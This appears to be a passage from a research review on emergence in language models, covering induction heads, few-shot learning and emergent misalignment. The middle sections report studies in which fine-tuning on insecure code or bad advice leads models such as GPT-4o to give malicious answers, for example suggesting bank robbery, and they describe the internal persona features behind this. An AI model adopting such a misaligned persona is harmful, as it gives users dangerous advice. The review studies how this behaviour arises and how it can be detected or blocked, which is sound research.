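Researchers call the copying head the induction head, although it depends on the previous-token head. Because the procedure works for any pair of tokens, they can detect induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice. During the repetition, an induction head attends to the first copy of the token that should come next. A standard one-layer model cannot do this, because the induction head needs the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The copying task that Lavie and colleagues analysed represents only the previous-token head.

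### Is the improvement in in-context learning sudden?

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic made the original case for induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They followed 34 transformers through training, with one run of each. Their in-context learning score, averaged over many texts, is

score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token

A model that makes good use of earlier text has a lower loss on the later token, so its score is further below zero. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses was under 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

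Induction heads formed in the same window, and the total loss fell faster for a while, leaving a visible bump in its curve. Olsson and colleagues also looked at individual tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter novel. After the change, the model was better at completing the recurring name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so a model that had just learned to copy would predict it again.

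The loss is a continuous metric, so the scoring rule did not create the jump. But only the small models have closely spaced snapshots, about 50 million tokens apart. Most of the large models have only one snapshot inside the window, at about 4.3 billion tokens. In the small models, the change came at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens of training. But the learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because a change in architecture moved the jump while the training schedule stayed the same.

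By this measure, in-context learning meets the sudden-improvement criterion if a steep rise counts as sudden, even without a literal discontinuity. The result is different for few-shot learning, which is what most researchers mean by in-context learning and in which a model has to work out a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured few-shot accuracy at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Average accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, near step 1,000, and then climbed gradually until the end of training. Eight checkpoints are too few to rule out a small jump at the start, but the long climb after it does not meet the criterion.

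### Do few-shot tasks improve together?

Yin and Steinhardt's published accuracy curve averages 19 tasks, including naming opposites and translating words. If accuracy on all 19 had risen mostly in one jump at the same step, the average would have jumped too. The average rose gradually, so much of the improvement on individual tasks must have happened either gradually or at different times. Separate curves for each task would show which. The in-context learning score cannot be used for this because it averages over all kinds of text.

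Comparing models of different sizes doesn't support a link between induction heads and few-shot arithmetic either. Few-shot arithmetic, one of the examples of emergence that Wei and colleagues gave in 2022, jumped only at 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 models. But the in-context learning score ended at about the same level in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads in a model a thousandth of that size, so a lack of them is very unlikely to have held back the smaller GPT-3 models.

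Some evidence suggests that one head can serve several tasks. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in another language. Another, given lines such as "April frog" and "blue cherry", each followed by a number for its category, directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. These are hand-picked examples from a finished model, so they don't show when each ability appeared. In-context learning has therefore not been shown to meet the simultaneous-gains criterion, and the gradual average is evidence that few-shot tasks don't meet it.

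### Are induction heads the structure?

The answer depends partly on which wording of the structure criterion applies. In the 2025 wording, the structure is that earlier text helps predict later text. The in-context learning score measures almost exactly that, so using it to measure both the structure and the capability would be circular. A head's attention on repeated random sequences is a better order parameter, because it is measured on different data and does not use the loss.

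The 2024 wording also requires the structure to be instrumental, and Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture. An attention head finds tokens by comparing a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position. They let each head blend every key with the one before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The head learns a value of s between 0 and 1 during training. If s is small, the head can search by preceding token without help from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning for the first time, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. This strongly supports a causal role, although the change would also help any other mechanism that depends on the preceding token.

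Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from finished models. In small models without feed-forward layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no such results for their large models and graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
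| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They warned that other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers might form at the same time and might matter more in large models.

Later work on few-shot learning supports this. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

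Yin and Steinhardt identified the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads in each of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads could remove some of the function-vector mechanism too. When they removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models with over a billion parameters fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced it substantially.

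This comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot prompts and selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces but does not remove this bias. The results for the in-context learning score were closer to those of Olsson and colleagues. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the score more than function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. In the smallest models, neither group had a clear effect.

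Induction heads could still be a step towards few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared abruptly near step 1,000, while function-vector heads strengthened gradually from about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and no heads changed in the opposite direction. But other function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, so not every head has to go through that stage. Şahin and colleagues' experiment also counts against the idea that few-shot learning depends strictly on induction heads, because models with suppressed copying began to learn more abstract tasks at about the usual time.

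Induction heads meet even the 2024 wording of the structure criterion for predicting repeated text in small attention-only models. They do not meet it for few-shot learning in larger models, where function-vector heads are the better candidate. Function-vector heads strengthen gradually, which fits the gradual rise in few-shot accuracy, but accuracy began to rise long before these heads became strong. They are also a poor order parameter, because their score itself measures few-shot performance.

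### What "emergent" means in emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the controls, in which neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect.

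Researchers called this misalignment emergent because it was unexpectedly broad. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) still defines it as misalignment that spreads far beyond the subject of the training data, and does not mention a jump. A case can therefore count as emergent misalignment without meeting the sudden-improvement criterion. The three criteria also concern capabilities, whereas this fine-tuning mainly changes which answers a model tends to give. To apply the criteria here, a researcher has to treat the share of misaligned answers as the performance measure and the number of fine-tuning steps as the scaling axis.

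### Does misalignment appear suddenly?

According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner and colleagues, 2025) reported a sharp transition. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and also saw the share of misaligned answers rise sharply soon after training began.

But the usual scoring method can exaggerate a jump. A second language model rates each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and researchers count coherent answers rated below 30 as misaligned. Suppose the ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls from 60 to 20 in steps of ten points. The share below 30 then rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. The ratings are also coarse in practice. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*,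 Nadaf (2026) found that the rating model used only about ten different values, and therefore relied mainly on a continuous measure, the difference in log-probability between a misaligned answer and an aligned one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a smoother pattern. In most of their combinations of model and data, misalignment increased roughly logarithmically as the loss on the training examples fell. Misalignment could still jump over training steps, because if the loss drops suddenly, misalignment can rise suddenly too and still follow a smooth curve when plotted against loss.

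The best evidence on timing comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and saved a checkpoint about every five steps in runs of roughly 40 steps. They used average ratings over 720 sentence completions, so no threshold could create a jump, and subtracted the effect of fine-tuning on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the insecure and secure versions stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. By that step, the model had learned 93% of the coding task.

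Most of the other models did not follow this pattern. Only two of the 12 became significantly misaligned with both seeds, three with one seed, and seven with neither. Therefore, at most some of the runs meet the sudden-improvement criterion.

### Is the change broad, and does it come all at once?

Fine-tuning a model on incorrect advice in one subject often makes it misaligned in others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They tested three seeds of each model on 44 prompts on other subjects. Every set of incorrect advice produced misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. For example, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

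Misalignment spreads unevenly, and control training does not always produce less of it. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between questions put to the same kind of fine-tuned model. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, training on insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, while training on similar code with an educational purpose produced 4.5 to 8.0%. The contrast that defined the original finding was therefore absent at that scale.

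The simultaneous-gains criterion also requires the changes to begin together, so breadth at the end of training is not enough to meet it. Schreiber and Goldstein provide some evidence on timing because they tracked truthfulness separately, using TruthfulQA. Both measures got worse in five of their runs. The table gives the last step before each decline became statistically significant.

| Model and seed | General misalignment | Loss of truthfulness |
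|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 3 |

In three runs, the dates of the two declines are within about one checkpoint of each other. In the other two runs with both declines, the dates differ by more than half the run, and a different decline comes first in each. Another ten runs showed only one of the declines. The dates are imprecise because a small decline may exist for some time before a test can detect it, but the results do not suggest that one event reliably changes both behaviours.

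Training on bad medical advice lowered all 12 models' scores on the alignment test early, while they were still learning the task. This effect looks more consistent, but it is weaker evidence of a broad change because many of the test questions concern harm and safety, which the medical examples also involve. The evidence so far supports a broad change in some models, but it doesn't show that the parts of that change begin at the same time.

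### Is there a shared structure?

The evidence for a common internal cause is much stronger. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse dictionary on GPT-4o's internal activity and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One such feature responds to what they call a toxic persona. Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models suppressed such answers. The feature's activity sometimes signaled that a training procedure would cause misalignment before the misalignment appeared in the models' sampled answers.

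*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. Both studies intervened only on finished models, so neither is a blocking test.

Nadaf blocked a structure during fine-tuning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the same answers after instructions describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in its internal activity gave a few directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones, even before anyone had fine-tuned the model to misbehave.

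Removing the directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These results come close to passing both the blocking test and the supplying test. They fail the specificity test, because the blocked model did not learn the narrow bad behaviour either. It may have avoided broad misalignment only because it had not learned what the examples taught.

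Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model's activity towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five every time. They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model:

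| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets from the same layers, and the test prompts differed from those used to rank the heads. Haseeb and Tahir therefore included the two controls missing from the attention-patching experiment on Pythia. But the final test had only nine prompts, and all three versions started from the same model, so shared heads are less surprising than they would be in unrelated models.

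These results fit the structure criterion only in part. The criterion requires the model to learn a regularity as the capability appears, but Nadaf's directions existed before fine-tuning. The model may learn only to answer as a persona it can already represent. A researcher could still use the strength of that persona as an order parameter. But most of the experiments on personas and heads compare models only before and after training, so they do not show whether the persona's strength rises together with misalignment.

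### Do the weights and the behaviour change together?

Rao and colleagues tested whether a sudden change in the weights accompanies the change in behaviour. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small additional matrices called adapters. In the simplest version, two vectors describe the whole adapter, which makes its path through training easy to follow. If v(t) is one of these vectors at step t, the measure is the cosine of the angle between

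v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t)

The measure is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it turns back completely. Turner and colleagues had linked a sharp turn to the start of misalignment. Rao and colleagues found a turn near step 200 when they first trained the model on bad financial advice, but the turn did not match the misalignment rates. When they switched to good advice and back to bad, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether or not the model was becoming more misaligned.

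This casts doubt on the turn as a general order parameter, but the comparison is flawed. As printed, it compares the turn in a run with a single adapter with misalignment rates from a run with adapters throughout the model. Unless this is a mistake in the reference, the two measurements need not coincide.

Rao and colleagues also found that a difference in answer length could produce a misleading result. Their misaligned model at first seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, bad training could misalign the model again.

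Misalignment may also be too small a part of what fine-tuning changes to show up clearly in the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment made up only about 3% of the total behavioural change and deteriorated last, after style and persona had changed. A large turn in the weights could therefore reflect a change in style, and an order parameter for misalignment would have to exclude changes in style.

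### What outsiders cannot check

A full test needs frequent checkpoints, repeated runs and access to a model's internals. For the strongest commercial models, outside researchers usually have none of these. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not tell when misalignment began in GPT-4o, the model that made the phenomenon known. They could only train it again with a lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues could examine GPT-4o's internal activity because they worked at OpenAI.

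Outsiders can partly make up for missing checkpoints by fine-tuning separate copies on, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. Each copy is a different run, so chance can shift the points on the curve, and the learning-rate schedule may differ too. The method also doesn't show the model's internals. Models with downloadable weights are much better for studying misalignment, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the fine-tuning and save a checkpoint at every step.

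Downloadable weights are less useful for studying in-context learning, because it develops during the original training and most developers publish only the finished model. Repeating that training with ten seeds would cost far too much for a large model. Olsson and colleagues, who worked for the developer, still had only one training run of each model, at most 15 snapshots of each large model, and no results from removing attention heads in the large models.

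Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that companies give fine-tuning customers access to checkpoints and tools for monitoring alignment. Outsiders could then test the strongest models for sudden improvement and simultaneous gains, but they would still need access to the weights or internal activity to test for a structural change.

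## Other definitions of emergence and how to judge a partial pass

Outside researchers who find a sudden gain on several tasks but cannot examine the model have good evidence for only two of the three criteria. How much this partial pass is worth depends on what "emergence" should mean. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a definition from complex-systems research that makes every ability of a neural network emergent, because programmers design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. Hardly any of the abilities that made the term popular have met the strictest standard so far.

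### Emergence as a shorter description

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets the strictest standard. It calls a capability emergent only if the network has reorganised so that a new, shorter description of the network can still predict its behaviour. The capability does not have to appear suddenly or surprise observers.

Their central idea is coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones. A physicist could describe a fluid by listing the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics ignores the molecules and uses bulk quantities such as total mass and pressure. Those quantities predict the flow so well that information about single molecules adds almost nothing. In the terms of Krakauer and colleagues, the bulk description "screens off" the details. For a network with weights w and a short description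 m, this means that, at least approximately,

P(behaviour | m, w) = P(behaviour | m)

Two training runs with the same m should therefore behave alike, however much their weights differ. Training loss is a very short description, but it leaves out too much to meet this standard. Du and colleagues did find that models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a counterexample from Elhady and colleagues, who trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque text, one of them with 20% English mixed in. The copies predicted Basque almost equally well, but the accuracy of the copy with English jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, and the other copy never made this gain.

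Krakauer and colleagues say that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more components of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation can be described in a new way.
3. Compression: the model works better because it uses compressed representations.
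4. Novel bases: the model finds a small "alphabet" of elements with which it can encode the patterns in its data.
5. Generalisation: what the model acquires on one task helps it solve different ones.

Neither abruptness nor gains on several tasks is required, since abruptness appears only in the second condition and gains on several tasks only in the fifth. The list is looser than the definition because a model could meet the fifth condition on test scores alone. The list makes most sense as a set of signs that a shorter description exists, with the description itself as the minimum requirement.

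### Why behaviour is not enough

Krakauer and colleagues set a high bar for emergence in language models because of where the models get their structure. In what they call knowledge-out systems, complex behaviour comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are bonded, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. Knowledge-in systems, such as organisms, economies and language models, absorb structure from a complex environment.

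A knowledge-in system can still show emergence. In a flock, for example, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. But training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually. In the extreme case, the model would match its data detail by detail and have no shorter description, though it could still pass many tests.

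A capability can improve suddenly without being emergent. Krakauer and colleagues compare a sudden gain to a computer program that works only once someone adds its final control loop. The program's performance then jumps, even though nothing has emerged.

They also doubt the comparison with physical phase transitions, because temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" refers to a vast collection of interdependent words or parameters. This objection is weaker for the artificial language of Lubana and colleagues, where the number of training steps measures only the amount of data.

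### How this compares with the structure criterion

Both standards require the model to have acquired something more general than a jump in scores alone can show. Krakauer and colleagues name Chen and colleagues' work on grammatical attention in BERT as a candidate for emergence, and that work also comes close to meeting the three criteria.

The standards differ over what the model must acquire. Under the 2025 wording of the structure criterion, learning a regularity in the data is enough. Krakauer and colleagues would say this may be learning without emergence. They want to know which internal variables encode the regularity and whether those variables predict the model's behaviour without the rest of the weights. The 2024 wording, which refers to "instrumental" structure, is closer to their view but does not require the structure to be compact.

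Krakauer and colleagues' definition can also apply to a model whose training nobody tracked. Their example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. The three criteria require a learning curve, so they cannot be applied to such a model. Krakauer and colleagues still don't say whether OthelloGPT shows emergence, because another analysis found a large "bag of heuristics" instead of a compact model, and because they see only weak evidence that the network uses its board representation.

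Krakauer and colleagues do not always apply their standard so strictly. They accept Guth and Ménard's result on image-recognition networks as an emergent capability. As these networks grow, their test loss falls, rises to a peak and falls again. At the peak, the statistical pattern of the weights changes from one mathematical form to another. As Krakauer and colleagues describe it, the evidence is that the two changes coincide. This kind of evidence counts under the 2025 structure criterion.

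Lubana and colleagues could best reply that learning the right regularity is already a form of coarse-graining. Their language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, so a complete table of valid pairs has 16.2 million entries. A learner that discovers the ten classes needs only 18,900 labels, one for each entity and property. An entity's class screens off its identity when the learner decides which properties are valid, just as pressure screens off the individual molecules. An order parameter is also a coarse-grained variable, and the percolation model uses a single number, the density of links, to predict how far a transition will shift.

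This reply shows that a shorter description of the language exists, but not that the network uses one. The density of links is a property of the training data, not of the network. If the network had an internal variable for an entity's class, and swapping it changed which properties the network accepted, the experiment would satisfy both standards.

The stricter standard is also incomplete, because Krakauer and colleagues do not say how short a description must be or how well it must predict. A single number may be too crude, while 16,000 features may predict well without simplifying much. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) lists several formal measures, including one that compares how much information a causal model carries before and after coarse-graining, but notes that they can rank the same system differently. A researcher who applies the standard therefore has to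 choose the measure in advance, much as one who uses the three criteria has to choose a tolerance.

### A mechanistic standard and a looser one

Berti and colleagues turn the view of Krakauer and colleagues into three questions. Does a low-dimensional circuit track the ability? Does intervening on the circuit change the behaviour? Does the circuit screen off the weights? They consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and they report that most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei and colleagues have not been tested in this way. Their survey is inconsistent, however, because elsewhere they describe emergent abilities as ones that appear abruptly at a certain scale.

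One of their better examples is a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) of how language models continue abstract patterns such as ABA. Some attention heads in early layers convert the tokens into variables, heads in middle layers continue the pattern in those variables, and later heads turn the predicted variable back into a token. A simple decoder recovered the variable with over 98% accuracy even for tokens it had not been trained on, so the representation does not depend on which tokens fill the pattern. Removing heads provided causal evidence for this account.

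Yang and colleagues found this mechanism in three families of models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but four GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters lacked a robust version of it. Berti and colleagues suggest that it appears above some threshold of size or training data. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the largest GPT-2 model is nearly as big as the smallest of the others. The mechanism does well on the three questions, but the comparison gives little evidence of when or how suddenly it forms.

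In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues use a broader term, "phase transition", for any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or representations. They do not assume that the two change at the same time or discontinuously. The term therefore suits modular addition, where the circuit grew slowly and accuracy rose late. But a reader cannot tell from the term whether the scores, the internals or both have changed. It works as a label for something to investigate, and they say it is still an open question which shifts in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

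### Does a capability have to help with several tasks?

The modular-addition network is a good test of the simultaneous-gains criterion because researchers understand its mechanism almost completely. It performs only one task, so it fails Lubana and colleagues' definition, but it comes as close as any network to passing the other two standards.

The number of tasks seems a poor test of whether a capability is emergent, because the circuit would be the same if a second task also used it. A researcher could even create a second task by testing even and odd sums separately. Simultaneous gains across tasks are useful indirect evidence when nobody can look inside the model, but they add little once a researcher has found the mechanism and intervened on it.

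The criterion concerns the importance of a capability rather than whether the network has reorganised. Someone who wants to forecast broad changes in what models can do could still reasonably call only general structures emergent.

### Does the improvement have to be sudden?

Barez and colleagues note that factual knowledge often accumulates slowly, and knowing more facts helps with quizzes, reading and translation. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly treats two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, as non-emergent because scores on them improve consistently with scale. A gradual gain fails both the sudden-improvement and the simultaneous-gains criteria.

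Krakauer and colleagues would probably also reject a store of separate facts, but because it has no short description. The definitions disagree about compact rules that are learned gradually. The linear-attention layer that Lavie and colleagues studied shifted gradually towards copying the previous token. It ended with a simple mechanism that predicts its output, so it could count as emergent for Krakauer and colleagues but not for Lubana and colleagues. A new organisation therefore doesn't have to appear suddenly. Suddenness matters instead for identifying capabilities that a developer might fail to foresee.

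Broad gains in knowledge are also weak evidence of a shared structure. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B and tested each fact in six formats, such as multiple choice and filling in a blank. A fact counted as learned in a format once the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for chance, passed 0.6. If all formats drew on one store, a fact the model could retrieve in one format should have been available in every other format the model had mastered. This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations.

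That figure may exaggerate the separation, because a fact that arrived even one checkpoint late counted as a failure. But an experiment on the internals of OLMo-2-7B also suggests a separation. For facts about official languages, removing a small set of components reduced accuracy on one fact in one format by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

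A model can also learn many facts suddenly even if they share no structure. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the data, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it learned them. Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever lowers the loss most. A sudden gain on many questions about the biographies would then mean that storing them had become a better use of that capacity.

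### Does the model have to learn a structure?

A model that learns an answer format can meet the first two criteria without learning anything about the subjects tested. Suppose it starts answering with the letter the scoring program requires instead of a full sentence, and its scores in every subject jump. If engineers had changed the scoring program to accept sentences, the scores would have jumped without any change in the model.

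A definition therefore needs something like the structure criterion, although the format can satisfy that criterion. The mechanistic standard has the same weakness, because a single internal feature might control the format, and that would satisfy the three questions of Berti and colleagues. Such a feature would predict whether the model answers with a letter, but not whether the letter is correct. Under either standard, then, the verdict depends on naming the capability precisely.

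Format effects are common. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that some benchmarks favour choosing a letter and others favour comparing the probabilities of the full answers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied the wider practice of using knowledge of a test's tasks during training. It reports that apparent emergence largely disappears after adjusting for this practice, even where the choice of metric could not explain the emergence. After the adjustment, accuracy on MMLU starts to rise at a much smaller scale. To remove such effects, a researcher can give every model the same short training in the format before testing.

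### How the definitions classify the cases

Three-digit addition is the hardest of the common examples to classify. Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer had three digits and the errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. Exact-match accuracy rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models and by about 19 between the last two, while accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling and then 13. The apparent acceleration could therefore come entirely from the scoring rule.

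Berti and colleagues provide some evidence of a relevant structure. They describe internal states in which language models store partial results as they work through a sum digit by digit, but they do not show that these states appear at the model size where the score jumps. The table compares addition with the other cases.

| Definition | Circuit for one task | Separate facts, learned gradually | Answer format, learned suddenly | Three-digit addition |
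|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: smaller models lack it, larger ones have it | Yes, if smaller models lack it | Yes, if smaller models lack them | Yes, if smaller models lack it | Yes |
| Lubana and colleagues: three criteria | No, only one task | No, no jump | Yes for the format, no for the subjects tested | Not shown |
| Krakauer and colleagues: shorter description | Yes, if the circuit predicts behaviour | No, unless the model compresses them | Possibly for the format, no for the subjects tested | Not shown |
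| Berti and colleagues: mechanism and intervention | Yes, if interventions confirm it | No, without a compact mechanism | Possibly for the format, no for the subjects tested | Not shown |
| Barez and colleagues: "phase transition" as a qualitative shift | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| CSET: complex-systems sense | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Reporting a partial pass

It is more useful to report what the researcher measured and which parts of the claim the measurements support than to answer only "yes" or "no", which hides the differences in this table.

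The report should begin with the scaling axis and the metric. Cho's *Defining emergence* calls emergence weak if the curve is steeper around one point than anywhere else by a chosen margin, and strong if this remains true after reasonable changes to both axes. Such changes include replacing the number of training steps with the overall size of the weights, or taking the logarithm of the score. Cho suggests allowing all changes that preserve order. Taken literally, that would prevent any smooth curve, however steep, from counting as strongly emergent, because one can always stretch the horizontal axis until the curve becomes a straight line. A researcher should instead choose a few sensible changes beforehand and report the result for each.

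It also helps to measure abruptness. Alongside breakthroughness, Zhao and colleagues give a measure called linearity, which is the total rise divided by the root mean square of the steps between neighbouring scores. For a curve with n steps that never falls, linearity is n if the rise is even and √n if it all happens in one step. Six scores of 0 followed by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have infinite breakthroughness but a linearity of 6, halfway between 3 for a single jump and 9 for an even climb.

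The tasks come next, including the controls, the prompts and any worked examples in the prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the distribution of questions as part of any claim about emergence, because a mixture of questions can create a jump in the average score. Suppose accuracy on the easy half of a benchmark goes from 60% to 50% to 70% as models grow, while accuracy on the hard half goes from 20% to 30% to 50%. The average stays at 40%, then jumps to 60%, although the hard half improved throughout. Separate curves for easy and hard questions would show this.

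The report should also state the tolerance for calling gains simultaneous and the threshold for calling a task learned. It should include results for other thresholds, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice. Elhelo and colleagues repeated their analysis with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the failure rate stayed close to 50%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 50.3% at the main threshold to 33.5% at 0.8, partly because fewer combinations remained to test.

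Finally, the researcher should name the order parameter, say whether it was fixed in advance, and describe any intervention together with its controls. If there was none, the report should say so. A short label can then summarise the result:

| What the researcher showed | Suitable label |
|---|---|
| One score jumps, and a suitable continuous metric jumps too | Abrupt on one task |
| Several tasks jump within the tolerance and the controls do not | Shared jump, structure unknown |
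| An order parameter also tracks the shared jump across seeds | Shared jump, structure identified, cause untested |
| Blocking or supplying the structure moves the shared jump and leaves the controls alone | Shared jump, structure shown to contribute |
| A compact mechanism forms and performance rises gradually | Gradual gain, mechanism known |
| Interventions confirm a mechanism in a finished model only | Mechanism known, onset unknown |

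The labels can include qualifications. Three-digit addition could fairly be labeled "abrupt on one task under exact match, with continuous metric and structure not established", and modular addition "abrupt on one task, with a known mechanism that formed gradually".
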